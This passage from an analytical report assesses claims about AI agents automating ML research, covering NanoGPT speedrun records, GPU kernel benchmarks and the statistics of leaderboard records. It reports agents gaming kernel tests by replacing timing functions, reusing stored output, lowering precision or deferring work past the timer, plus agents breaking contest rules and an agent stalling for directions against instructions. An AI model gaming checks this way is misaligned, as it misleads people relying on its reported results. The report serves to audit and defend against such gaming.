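The four jointly credited records each name a human and an agent, but METR could not tell how closely people had directed the work. The AI-assisted label can also understate AI use, because it applies only when the official history credits an agent. A contributor who used a coding assistant without disclosing it would appear to have worked alone.

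Prime Intellect gives a much fuller account of what people did. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were working on. The more important interventions came when an agent broke the contest's rules or spent too long on one method. Early on, staff also had to make clear that the goal was to keep lowering the record, not just to beat 3,500 steps. Claude repeatedly stopped and asked for directions despite instructions to continue, which left about 22 idle hours in its first run.

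After one restart, Claude happened to look at the contest's public repository again and found Contra-Muon, a human contributor's method that became part of the 2,930-step recipe. Neither agent reliably checked for new human work once it had started. In a separate run, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Humans therefore contributed most by supplying methods for the agents to combine, which a count of interventions does not include.

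The agents carried out about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, or 73 days on a single machine with eight of them. That total covers every session, including the failed search for novel ideas, so the last 60 steps account for only part of it. For the four earlier records, nobody disclosed how much compute the agents used or how many attempts failed. A 1% gain from a handful of experiments would suggest that many more are within reach, while the same gain after thousands of failures might mean that the agents are near the limit of what they can find. To get comparable figures, METR later ran its own agents on the speedrun with fixed budgets.

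### Where the ideas came from

A speedrun record can be set using only existing ideas. To find out how much originality the speedrun has required, METR used Claude Code to help classify all 77 records by the depth of their main idea.

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Using a library or tuning a setting | Upgrading PyTorch |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases |
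| Deep | A novel idea, or an unobvious use of one from elsewhere | Storing information about pairs of tokens in a compact table |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer |

Shallow and moderate changes together produced a speedup of about 21-fold, out of 31-fold in total. Because speedups multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Measured in doublings, the shallow and moderate changes contributed 4.4 out of 5. Record 12, for instance, gained 30% mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool for one of the model's most compute-intensive operations. The switch was simple, even though the tool itself was sophisticated.

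METR also asked where each idea came from. Ideas that contributors took directly from papers or libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, ideas they adapted gave 3.0-fold, and ideas they invented for the speedrun gave 1.6-fold. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, when contributors were mostly catching up with published research, but a third of the later records were inventions.

These figures probably understate the value of deep ideas, since some shallow tuning works only because of an earlier invention. Even so, an agent's shallow work is worth taking seriously. An agent that could do only shallow and moderate work, but did it cheaply and continuously, could have produced most of the contest's progress. It could not have supplied new deep ideas. If agents keep this limitation, their pace will depend on how quickly people invent things for them to apply.

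All four jointly credited records were shallow or moderate, and none contained an invention. Hiverge's record improved how the GPUs share work and adjusted some of the model's internal connections. Locus merged several operations into one kernel, and Aster made kernels use memory more efficiently. Station's record raised the minimum learning rate and began training on shorter sequences. Station also found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring the window_size setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Finding such a bug earns little credit for depth on METR's scale, but it is a valuable part of research.

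These four cases are weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people. If agents were exactly as inventive as the later contributors, each record would have a two-thirds chance of containing no invention, and the chance of four such records in a row would be (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. If agents were half as inventive, the chance would be (5/6)⁴, or about 48%. The likelihood ratio therefore favours the less inventive agents by only 2.4. The first probability would fall below 5% only after eight records without an invention.

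Even that ratio depends on a fair sample, and these records are not one. Specialist teams built the four systems, chose where to apply them and reported the successes. Two of the four records are purely kernel work, which a good engineer may be able to do without a new research idea. Recent records have also had little time to reach the top category, because a breakthrough must be widely adopted.

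It is harder to determine whether an agent invented an idea or remembered it. METR distinguishes between direct contamination, where the model has seen the contest's own code in training, and indirect contamination, where it has read about the technique elsewhere. Starting the agent from the latest record deals with the direct kind, because no better solution exists to copy. Neither this nor cutting off internet access removes the indirect kind. The agents in Prime Intellect's August runs worked offline, and their winning methods all resembled ones in the literature.

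Recursive had the same problem on the nanochat task. Its system started from a plain, untuned model and beat the best solution from a community of people and their agents. The company cautioned that the system may not have rediscovered the techniques independently, because the underlying models may already have learned many of them in training.

A partial check is to compare when an idea first became public with the model's training cutoff. This requires knowing where the idea first appeared, which may not be in a paper. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the improvements behind that drop were unpublished outside the contest's repository. The post then explained them publicly, so later models could have learned them from it.

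Contamination changes which ability a record is evidence for, though the record still stands because the code is faster than anything before it. An agent that recombines known techniques well is evidence that AI will take over much of the routine work of research. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI could keep progress going without new human ideas, which is closer to the deciding question on the threshold view.

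### From reproducing records to setting them

In 2025, agents had trouble reproducing even known improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent started with the code for one record and had to reproduce the next. Over 6,840 runs, the best agents recovered less than half of the speedup people had achieved, even when given hints describing the change.

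By mid-2026, agents were beating the human record, at least briefly. This is a considerable change in about a year, and it makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current ability. It does not mean that agents had become better than the community at the contest as a whole, because they made their gains by adding to the latest human solutions. People then lowered the optimizer-track record from the agents' 2,930 steps in May to 2,600 by August.

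In NanoGPT-Bench, a harder test, agents can't see the recent human solutions. The company Intology, which also built Locus, gave them about 2.7 days on an eight-GPU machine without internet access. Prime Intellect reports that they recovered under 10% of the progress people had made in five months. Five months is about 55 times as long as 2.7 days, so an agent that recovered more than 2% would have made faster progress per calendar day than the community did on average, although the first gains are usually the easiest. In longer runs on the optimizer track, Prime Intellect's best agent closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record.

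The percentage that agents recover depends heavily on the task, the time allowed and the point of comparison. A rise in it is informative only if these stay the same across model generations. A forecaster who compared "under half" in 2025 with "under 10%" in a later test might infer that agents had got worse, but the later agents had to find the improvements without being told what they were.

### Whether the gain holds at larger scale

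The main track starts from a model with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest models have thousands of times as many. Some speedrun improvements depend on the model's small size or the exact hardware, and would save nothing elsewhere. For example, it is unclear how much Brunborg's lookup table would help a large model, which can memorise far more text by itself. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from its optimizer runs would work for training real models.

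Muon is the main reason not to dismiss small-scale results altogether. Inventing it didn't require a large training run, and it appeared in the contest's third record. METR reports that developers later used it to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models that were at the frontier of openly available systems.

Muon changes how the model adjusts its weight matrices. An ordinary update tends to be strong in a few directions and weak in most others. Muon makes the strengths, which mathematicians call singular values, roughly equal, so that the model also learns in the neglected directions. Computing these values exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon applies a simple formula several times instead. In the version from which Prime Intellect's agents started, each round turns a strength x into

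2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

A strength of 0.3 becomes 0.56 after one round, 0.88 after two and 1.00 after three, while a strength of 1 stays at 1. Nothing in this procedure is specific to a model with 124 million parameters, but that doesn't guarantee it will save compute in a larger one.

Other improvements from the contest have also worked in larger runs. In a January 2026 note quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy reported that nanochat could outscore the original GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests after about three hours of training, for about $73. OpenAI's original training run had cost about $43,000. Many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun's repository. Nanochat's training run took roughly a hundred times as long as the speedrun record at the time, on the same kind of machine, and the tests measured more than the loss that contestants had been trying to reduce. The run was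 still far smaller than frontier training runs.

The best evidence for transfer comes from trying the same change at several model sizes. The speedrun's medium track, which starts from a model with 350 million parameters, provides a first test that takes little compute. If a change saves 10% of the compute on the small model and 3% on the medium one, it will probably help little at the frontier. A saving that holds steady or grows is more promising. METR cites work by Gundlach and co-authors, who found in 2025 that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. A contest at one fixed size doesn't separate these from tricks that work only on small models, so two records with the same time saving may differ greatly in value for AI research.

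## Checking a kernel optimization result

A faster kernel raises fewer doubts about scale than a speedrun record does. It performs the same calculation as the kernel it replaces, so a model trained with it should learn just as well. The remaining doubts are mostly about how carefully its makers tested it and how much of a training run it affects.

Kernels suit automated search because a program can check a new kernel within seconds by comparing its output with that of a trusted reference program and timing the run. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's benchmark of 235 kernel problems. Under its timing rules, a kernel that takes one millisecond needs about 180 runs for each input size, which take less than a fifth of a second in total. By comparison, a single training run on the speedrun's optimizer track took Prime Intellect's agents about ten minutes on eight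 GPUs. An agent working on kernels can therefore test and discard hundreds of them.

When a failed attempt takes little time or compute, persistence helps more than originality. Bhakta (2026), an engineer who uses automated research loops, says in the talk *Autoresearch for Kernels* that they are good at picking sizes and tuning parameters but bad at novel ideas, which people still have to supply. This is one practitioner's experience, but it resembles what METR found in the agents' speedrun records.

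### Baseline and workload

An early study shows how much depends on the choice of tasks. In February 2025, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* took 250 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a piece of a model written in PyTorch and must produce a faster version with the same output. METR removed 45 as too weak. One faulty type was to compute the average of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into shares adding up to 1. That average is always 1/n, so a program could return it without calculating anything. METR also added 14 tasks based on recent systems such as DeepSeek-V3, because many of the original tasks used model designs from the mid-2010s.

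METR measured an average speedup of 1.81x, using the best result from three models on each task. This is a geometric mean, in which a doubling and a halving normally cancel out, but METR counted every failure as 1x, so slowdowns could not offset speedups. The same three models reached only 1.05x in the original KernelBench results. METR attributed the difference mainly to better agent software and prompts, so the jump is mostly not evidence of progress in the models.

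The 1.81x speedup was also measured against plain PyTorch code, which nobody had tried to make fast. METR found that its agents' kernels were never as sophisticated as the best open-source ones. It also estimated that a leading AI company spends about five engineer-years making each model design run efficiently.

SOL-ExecBench fixes several of these weaknesses. Its problems come from 124 recent models, and most cover about 16 input sizes. About a fifth involve the backward pass, which computes how to adjust a model's weights during training. Every problem still runs on a single GPU, so the benchmark leaves out communication between chips, which matters in large training runs. Its baselines are faster than plain PyTorch, but AI agents wrote them using only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so a system that beats them may still write slower kernels than an expert would.

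*Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system from the coding company Cursor that ran for three weeks on 27 GPUs. It beat the baseline on 149 of the 235 problems and achieved a geometric mean speedup of 1.38x. A month later, doubleAI's *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* reported an average speedup of 2.24x after one day of search, with wins on 90% of the problems. Cursor's 1.38x is lower than the 1.81x METR reported the year before, but Cursor's baseline was much harder to beat.

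Cursor's system also wrote a matrix multiplication kernel from scratch. The kernel reached 86% of the speed of cuBLAS, Nvidia's hand-tuned library, although it was up to 9% faster on some small cases. The system is ahead of agent-written PyTorch but somewhat behind the experts on matrix multiplication, one of the most heavily optimised operations in computing.

Baselines can also change within weeks. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which keeps training a language model while it works on a single problem. In January, its kernels for TriMul, an operation in the protein-structure model AlphaFold, beat the best human entries from a public contest on every type of GPU tested, with a 50% margin on Nvidia's A100. In February, *K-Search* (2026) cut the TriMul time on the newer H100 from 1,161 microseconds to 1,030.

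*EurekAgent* (2026) then re-timed the leading A100 kernels under identical conditions. Its figures imply that TTT-Discover's kernel was roughly 7% slower than the best leaderboard entry. Newer entries and different test conditions could both have contributed to this reversal. The compiler version alone can change a kernel's time by that much. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) ran TTT-Discover's unchanged kernel with three versions of the same compiler and measured 1,262, 1,229 and 1,164 microseconds.

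### Testing the output

A typical correctness test runs the kernel on a few random inputs of one size and accepts it if its output is close to the reference. This can miss serious errors. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes kernels that pass at the tested size and fail at others, for example because the code relies on a particular block size.

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, applied stricter tests to 2,638 AI-written kernels that an earlier system had accepted and timed. They found that 39.5% had faults that rounding error could not explain. Most of these kernels replaced an infinity or a NaN ("not a number", the marker for an invalid result) with an ordinary number, which could hide a fault during training. Without the test for this replacement, the share falls to 8.7%, which is a better guide to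 how often kernels fail in other ways, though the 39.5% figure is the relevant one for an engineer who wants a safe replacement kernel. The kernels came from a collection of training examples, so the best current systems may do better.

In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) examined a different problem, kernels that hand the main calculation to an existing library. They audited the decisions of six common testing programs, and 52–67% of the accepted kernels that received a verdict failed the audit. In the two main collections, 4–10% of accepted kernels showed wrong output, while 52–68% used library code for work they were supposed to do themselves. The original instructions had not banned libraries outright, so many kernels broke a rule that the auditors applied afterwards. Human reviewers using a looser rule still put the failure rate for those collections at 44–52%.

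A kernel that calls a library may be correct and even faster than the baseline. But much of the credit belongs to the library's engineers, so the result is weak evidence that AI can write kernels of that quality.

### Timing and false speedups

The main program adds jobs to a GPU's queue and carries on while the GPU works through them, so a timer that stops too early measures only how long it took to add the job. Repeated runs can also seem faster because the data is already in the chip's fast memory, or because the chip has changed its clock speed. SOL-ExecBench therefore waits for all the work to finish, clears the fast memory before each timed run, and fixes the clock speed.

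Faulty tests have made kernels look much faster than they are. *LARK* (2026) reports fake speedups of 50x to 120x from kernels that passed KernelBench's checks. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one such fault, in which a kernel that does nothing passes because the test reads memory that still holds the reference program's correct answer. METR removed one suspiciously fast result that it believed had this cause.

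A well-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing faster kernels that the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2025) covered the announcement and, in the same issue, called the episode a "blooper" and an example of AI winning by means its designers had not intended. Shah and Shrestha list several loopholes for this system and another called CUDA-L1, including reusing stored output, delaying the calculation until after the timer stops, and exploiting an input that never changes. Even without deliberate deception, a search that tries thousands of programs and keeps whatever scores best will tend to find any flaw in the test.

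During the development of SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues at Nvidia rejected 589 (14.5%) of their own agents' submissions for exploiting the test. In 259 of these, the kernel used less precise arithmetic than the problem required. Another 134 replaced the timing functions. Nvidia now gives each run fresh inputs, checks that the timing functions are intact, and has a language model review the code.

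Some faulty results may still have got through. doubleAI says a few of Cursor's kernels exploited the test, including the one with the widest lead over WarpSpeed. The two companies compete on this benchmark, but Cursor published its kernels, so outsiders can check the claim. Cursor's test pipeline rejects any result faster than the chip could physically achieve. This catches the most extreme errors, but a false speedup within that limit can pass.

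Recursive audited the baseline as well as its own work. Before comparing its nanochat result with the best one from a community of people and agents, it removed what it called minor reward hacks from the community's solution and reran it on ten random seeds. Leaving the hacks in would have inflated the baseline and made Recursive's improvement look smaller. A forecaster should check whether both results in a comparison have passed the same audit.

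### Distance from the hardware limit

A GPU can perform only so many calculations and move only so much data per second, however good the code. SOL-ExecBench uses these two limits to estimate the shortest possible running time, the "speed of light" (SOL) in its name. One of its problems requires moving about 126 megabytes, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's top rate, and doing arithmetic that takes about 0.06 milliseconds. The chip can do both at once, so the estimated minimum is the longer time, about 0.06 milliseconds.

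The score compares how far the baseline and the new kernel are from this limit. Call the time each takes beyond the limit its excess. Then:

score = baseline excess / (baseline excess + kernel excess)

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1.0. Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100.

| Kernel time (microseconds) | Speedup over baseline | Score |
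|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00x | 0.50 |
| 75 | 1.33x | 0.67 |
| 60 | 1.67x | 0.83 |
| 50 | 2.00x | 1.00 |

In June 2026, Recursive raised the best mean score on the benchmark from 0.699 to 0.754. If every kernel had the mean score, the runtime in the table's example would fall from 71.5 to 66.3 microseconds, a speedup of about 8%. If the baseline instead took ten times as long as the limit, the same rise in score would mean a speedup of about 24%. The speedup therefore depends on how the baseline compares with the limit, as well as on the gain in score.

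Scores also depend on the baseline and the kind of average. Nvidia's agents achieved a median score of 0.732 against plain PyTorch, but their kernels became the new baseline, against which they score 0.5 by definition. Cursor's median of 0.56 was measured against this optimised baseline and is not directly comparable with Recursive's mean.

Speedup alone is a poor guide to how much faster a kernel can still get. Lin and colleagues at Nvidia found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the limit. A kernel could be ten times as fast as the PyTorch version and still take more than ten times as long as the limit.

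The main reason not to extrapolate from kernel gains to an ever faster takeoff is that the hardware limits how fast a kernel can run. A kernel that takes four times the minimum possible time can double in speed only twice. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool that calculates these limits, estimates the average room for improvement over PyTorch at 10x to 36x, depending on the set of problems. That is about three to five doublings, and the optimised baselines have already used up some of them. Leading AI companies probably have less room, since their engineers already tune the most important kernels.

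This limit applies to a fixed calculation on a fixed chip. The estimate is based on the size of the data but not its values, so a method that exploits repeated values could beat it. A better chip would move the limit, and a new model design might not need the operation. Such changes could sustain progress for much longer, but finding them is a different kind of research from tuning a kernel, and success at one is only weak evidence of ability at the other.

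### The kernel's share of running time

Even a very large kernel speedup may hardly affect the whole program. If a kernel takes up a share p of the total running time and becomes s times as fast, then

new total time / old total time = 1 − p + p/s

This is Amdahl's law. The kernel's part of the time shrinks, while everything else takes as long as before.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best versions, found better ways to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. This made an important kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If the kernel originally took a fraction p of the training time, a speedup of s = 1.23 saves p × (1 − 1/1.23), or 0.187p. Setting that equal to 0.01 gives p = 0.053, so the kernel took about 5% of the training time. Because the 1% is rounded, the true share could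 be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

If the kernel had taken no time, training time would have fallen by about 5%. At the average pace that Cunningham and colleagues reported for algorithmic progress since 2019, the 1% saving equals about four days of progress, and the 5% saving would equal about three weeks.

The same calculation can check a published claim. Lin and colleagues at Cursor made an attention kernel 84% faster than a human-optimised version and measured a 3% improvement in how quickly a language model produced its first word. They estimated that the kernel took 2–5% of the time needed to process a prompt. Even at 5%, Amdahl's law allows an improvement of only about 2.3%. Measurement noise could explain the small difference, as could the kernel taking slightly more than 5% of the time, but a reported gain of 10% would have meant that something was wrong.

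The table shows the speedup of a whole training run for different shares of running time.

| Share of running time | Kernel 1.23x as fast | Kernel 2.24x as fast | Kernel takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01x | 1.03x | 1.05x |
| 20% | 1.04x | 1.12x | 1.25x |
| 50% | 1.10x | 1.38x | 2.00x |

WarpSpeed's 2.24x is an average over separate problems, and the benchmark does not weight them by the time they take in a real system. If the improved kernels took up half of a training run, a 2.24x speedup would make the run 1.38 times as fast. Agents that could improve every kernel in a model would achieve far more than AlphaEvolve's 1%, because the savings from each kernel add up. Communication between chips and the rest of the research process would still be bottlenecks.

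Amdahl's law also leaves out the engineers' time. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve reduced kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. For a company short of kernel engineers, that saving could matter more than the 1% cut in training time, because the engineers could spend those weeks on problems that have no automatic score.

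## What a run of records does and does not show

Reports of automated research often show forecasters a series of records or a chart of an agent's best score so far. Such a chart can never get worse, and it would keep improving even if nobody learned anything, because each attempt is another chance at an unusually good result. To judge a run of records, a forecaster first needs to know how many records luck alone would produce and how large they would be.

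### Records from luck alone

Suppose that every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, so nobody is getting any better. The latest of n attempts is a record only if it is the best of all n. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is 1/n. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, adds up these chances to get the expected number of records in n attempts:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

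The first attempt always counts as a record. On average, a hundred attempts produce about five records, and 10,000 produce about ten. These averages hold when the scores are independent draws from any single continuous distribution, so a forecaster can use them without knowing the distribution's shape.

Comparing the number of records with the number expected by chance gives a rough check on an autoresearch loop. The AutoScientists system kept seven changes out of roughly 64 on the nanochat task. If the changes had no effect and the system kept any that beat its best score so far, it would have kept nearly four on average, and seven or more less than 10% of the time. Most random changes make a model worse, so luck would probably have produced fewer than four. The count is therefore evidence of real improvement, though weaker evidence than seven successes might suggest.

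Long gaps between records are normal too. If attempt 1,000 sets a record, the next record has an even chance of coming after attempt 2,000. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts that the speedrun seemed saturated after a roughly 15-fold improvement in about eight months, but the record time then fell by another fifth.

### A surge of attempts

When contestants raise the total number of attempts from m to n, luck produces about ln(n/m) new records on average. Doubling the total therefore adds about 0.7 of a record, whether the doubling takes a year or a weekend. AI agents can double the total very quickly. In spring 2026, Prime Intellect's two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and set new records in every session.

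Suppose, for illustration, that people had made 2,000 comparable runs before the agents started. If the agents were exactly as good as the people, their 10,000 runs would have an 83% chance of including the best result of all 12,000, and would set about 1.8 new records on average. Those records would show that the agents had made more attempts, not that their attempts were any better.

Even a steady flow of records could come from either more attempts or better ones. If the number of attempts grows by half every month, luck alone will eventually produce a record in about a third of months. But a fixed number of attempts that steadily get better also produces records at a constant rate. Krug describes how Yang tried to separate these explanations for the Olympic Games. Yang estimated that the pool of athletes grew by 8% between Games, which by itself would give each event about a 7% chance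 of a new record. Athletes broke records much more often than that, so a larger pool could not be the whole explanation.

Records also become more frequent when attempts become more varied, even if the average attempt stays the same. An agent that starts to take bigger risks may therefore set more records without better judgement. To tell bigger risks from better judgement, a forecaster needs the scores of ordinary attempts as well as the best ones.

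### How good the best attempt looks

The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. This formula is somewhat too high for realistic numbers of attempts. For 650 draws it gives 3.6, but a correction term in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper on random walks, lowers this to about 3.1.

When METR (2026) ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, most of them different combinations of a few settings. Suppose none of these variants had any real effect, and noise gave each timing a standard deviation of 0.3%. The fastest variant would then look about 0.9% faster than the baseline. If the agent instead timed every variant eight times and took the average, the fastest would look only 0.3% faster.

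| Variants with no real effect | Expected records | Apparent best gain, one run each | Apparent best gain, eight runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.5% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.8% | 0.27% |
| 650 | 7.1 | 0.9% | 0.33% |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 1.2% | 0.41% |

These illusory gains are as large as many real ones. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a record that three students set for a Yale course after dozens of failed experiments. It cut the time by 0.6 seconds, or about 0.7%, to 81.2 seconds. If 650 useless variants were run once each, the best would appear to give a larger gain than that. METR's agents had instructions to confirm promising variants with eight runs, but for two of the older models, all the apparent progress still disappeared when METR reran their final programs.

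Because the best result grows slowly with the number of attempts, running more of them also has limited benefit. Going from 650 to 10,000 attempts, about 15 times as many, raises the expected best result by only about a quarter. The same would be true of real effects if an agent could only draw ideas from a fixed pool. A search can do much better if each success makes new improvements possible.

### The winner's curse

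Most real searches include useful, useless and harmful variants. The variant with the best measured score is likely to be good, but it is also likely to be lucky, so its score overstates its true value. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

Suppose the variants' true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2%, and timing noise is again 0.3% per run. The table compares three ways of searching.

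| Search | Total runs | Measured gain of the winner | True gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 variants, one run each | 650 | 1.1% | 0.35% |
| 81 variants, eight runs each | 648 | 0.55% | 0.43% |
| 650 variants, eight runs each | 5,200 | 0.7% | 0.55% |

When each variant is run only once, about two thirds of the winner's measured gain is luck. Testing 81 variants carefully takes the same resources and finds a better winner, though that winner's measured gain is half as large. An agent that tests fewer variants more carefully can make more real progress while its chart looks less impressive.

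Re-validation removes the exaggeration only if it uses fresh runs. In the earlier example with no real effects, the luckiest variant seemed 0.9% faster. If a tester runs it seven more times and averages all eight results, the original lucky run still adds a false gain of about 0.12%. If the tester discards that run, the expected gain is zero. The tester must also decide the number of runs beforehand, because stopping as soon as the average looks good would exaggerate the gain again.

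METR reran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times. With 0.3% noise, the average of 40 runs has a standard error of just under 0.05%, which is small enough to confirm a gain of a few tenths of a percent. The baseline also needs new runs, since machines differ. METR describes a contributor whose machine took 86.74 seconds to reproduce an official record of 86.10, and 86.22 seconds to run the contributor's new program. The new program looked slower than the official record, but it was 0.52 seconds faster than the old one on the same machine, so the maintainer subtracted 0.52 from the official record, which gave 85.58.

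A strict test guards against luck better for a single claim than for a long series of them. In Prime Intellect's eight-run test, a recipe exactly at the target has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, but an agent that submits 100 such recipes has almost a 10% chance that at least one will pass.

Some agents now handle noise well. Prime Intellect deliberately gave its agents only partial information about the noise, and in 62 of about 100 runs they measured it themselves. In 42 runs they also found that the same recipe on the same random seed gives slightly different results, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller differences between two recipes by running both on the same seed. The runs that measured the noise were concentrated near the top of Prime Intellect's results.

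The winner's curse also affects comparisons between AI models. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising. By then, two runs of the same model with the same software were typically 54 steps apart. If results are roughly normally distributed, the best of three runs would be about 40 steps ahead of that model's average. Luck could therefore easily explain the 35-step gap between the leading runs of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 after 24 hours, which stood at 3,010 and 3,045 steps. Fable 5 later reached 2,726 steps and Opus 5 reached 2,920, but Fable 5 ran for nearly nine days and Opus 5 for about three.

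### Reusing the same test

Machine learning contests usually score entries on hidden test data, and contestants use each score to decide what to try next, so their entries may gradually come to fit the peculiarities of that data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that requires no understanding of the problem. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that are more than half right, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. In a simulation with 4,000 test questions, the combined answers scored much better than chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on other questions.

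If contestants choose k entries without looking at earlier scores, the largest error grows roughly as √(ln k / n), where n is the amount of test data. Under the attack, it grows much faster with k, as √(k / n).

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so contestants learn nothing from small fluctuations. The error then grows at most as the cube root of (ln k / n), whatever strategy contestants use. The speedrun's statistical rule for accepting records works similarly, although agents can see the exact loss of every run they make.

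According to flukeskywalker's *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, the speedrun measures loss on the same 10,485,760 tokens each time. With that many tokens (n) and 10,000 attempts (k), √(ln k / n) is about 0.001 and √(k / n) is about 0.03. Both are only order-of-magnitude estimates, since the theory assumes a loss between 0 and 1, but overfitting from ordinary tuning should be much closer to the smaller figure. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 entries in a real Kaggle contest, where the public test set had only 3,600 items, and found little overfitting.

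Running many agents could weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant controls. A company that runs hundreds of agents, each with its own feedback from the test, resembles a contestant with hundreds of accounts.

In the speedrun, agents are more likely to overfit to the target loss than to the test data. METR's GPT-5.5 agent, for example, stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. This saved about 0.5% of the time, but the contest's maintainer said he would reject it as brittle. Rerunning the program would not expose such a problem, because the saving is real for that exact target. A tester would have to change the target or the model size.

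### How the size of records changes

A useful baseline treats records as lucky draws from an unchanging distribution, but real leaderboards do not follow it. If contestants made attempts at a constant rate and never improved, the wait between records would grow about 2.7-fold with each new record. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, found that actual waits stayed roughly constant or grew slowly. One proposed explanation is that contestants can combine each new technique with all the earlier ones, so the number of possible attempts grows exponentially. Erdil and Sevilla object that if we are free to assume any rate of attempts, we could fit almost any series of records.

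They studied 1,731 records in 25 categories of video game speedrunning, where players try to finish a game as quickly as possible. These contests have much longer histories than AI benchmarks. They also collected 1,552 improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks up to November 2021. Their model is a power law:

size of improvement number t = A × t^β × a random factor

For games, the size of an improvement is the logarithm of the ratio of the old time to the new one, which for small gains is close to the fraction of time saved. The exponent β was about −0.93, so improvement number 40 was typically about half as large as number 20. For machine learning, size is the change in the log-odds of an error, and β was about −0.57, so improvements shrank more slowly. The paper interprets this as a sign that the benchmarks were still far from their limits.

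| What the model predicted | Error when predicting no change | Error of the power-law model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the next game record | 3.33% | 3.20% |
| Game record eight weeks ahead | 3.99% | 3.17% |
| Latest machine learning improvement | 24.0% | 16.9% |

This measure of error gives extra weight to large misses. The gain in the first row looks small because a few huge improvements that no model predicted dominate the total. The power law did better on average absolute error, at 0.59% against 0.77%. Its error was also slightly lower than that of a moving average of recent improvements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

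The random factor matters most for takeoff. Its logarithm has a standard deviation of about 1, so the middle 95% of improvements at any point in a series span a factor of about 54. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that an improvement ten times larger than the recent norm should happen roughly once in 50 records, so a single jump of that size is compatible with an unchanged trend. Lasting changes of pace seem rarer. Only a few of the 25 game series showed one, and none clearly showed two, which left too few cases to model.

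The NanoGPT speedrun fits part of this description. METR reports that training time fell by 57% between January 2025 and April 2026, over about 63 records, and that no single record contributed more than 8%. That is an average of 1.3% per record. Given the spread that Erdil and Sevilla found, the largest of 63 such records should be about 8%, which is very close to what happened. But the average improvement per record did not shrink over time, although their power law predicts that it would.

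The two latest records cut the time by 41% and 83%. Under the same model, even the 41% cut had less than a one in 10,000 chance of happening at any given step. That record combined changes that could have been separate records, but Brunborg's use of idle processors shows that a contest can produce larger jumps than the power law allows when someone finds an overlooked resource. AI research as a whole may also have overlooked resources, but a jump on one leaderboard is little evidence of how many.

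### Testing for a change of slope

A forecaster who suspects that agents have sped up progress in a contest should plot the logarithm of the record time. Equal percentage gains then look equally large, and a constant rate of progress appears as a straight line.

An analyst should choose the date of the possible break before she looks at the results. The release date of a much more capable agent would be reasonable. If she tries many dates and reports the most striking one, she will often find a break that isn't there. With 20 independent tests that each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still be well above 5%.

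Next she fits the trend to only the records before that date and forecasts what would have happened without a break. Erdil and Sevilla do this by simulation. They draw the wait until the next record and then that record's size, repeat until they reach the forecast date, and run the process many times. An actual record well outside the simulated range is evidence that the trend has changed.

A forecaster can test whether the rate of records has doubled by counting them over a period in which the old trend predicts nine. If the old trend still holds, she would see 15 or more by luck about 4% of the time. If the rate has doubled, she should expect 18 and has about a 79% chance of seeing at least 15. NanoGPT contestants set about three and a half records a month between May 2024 and March 2026, so this test would take a little under three months.

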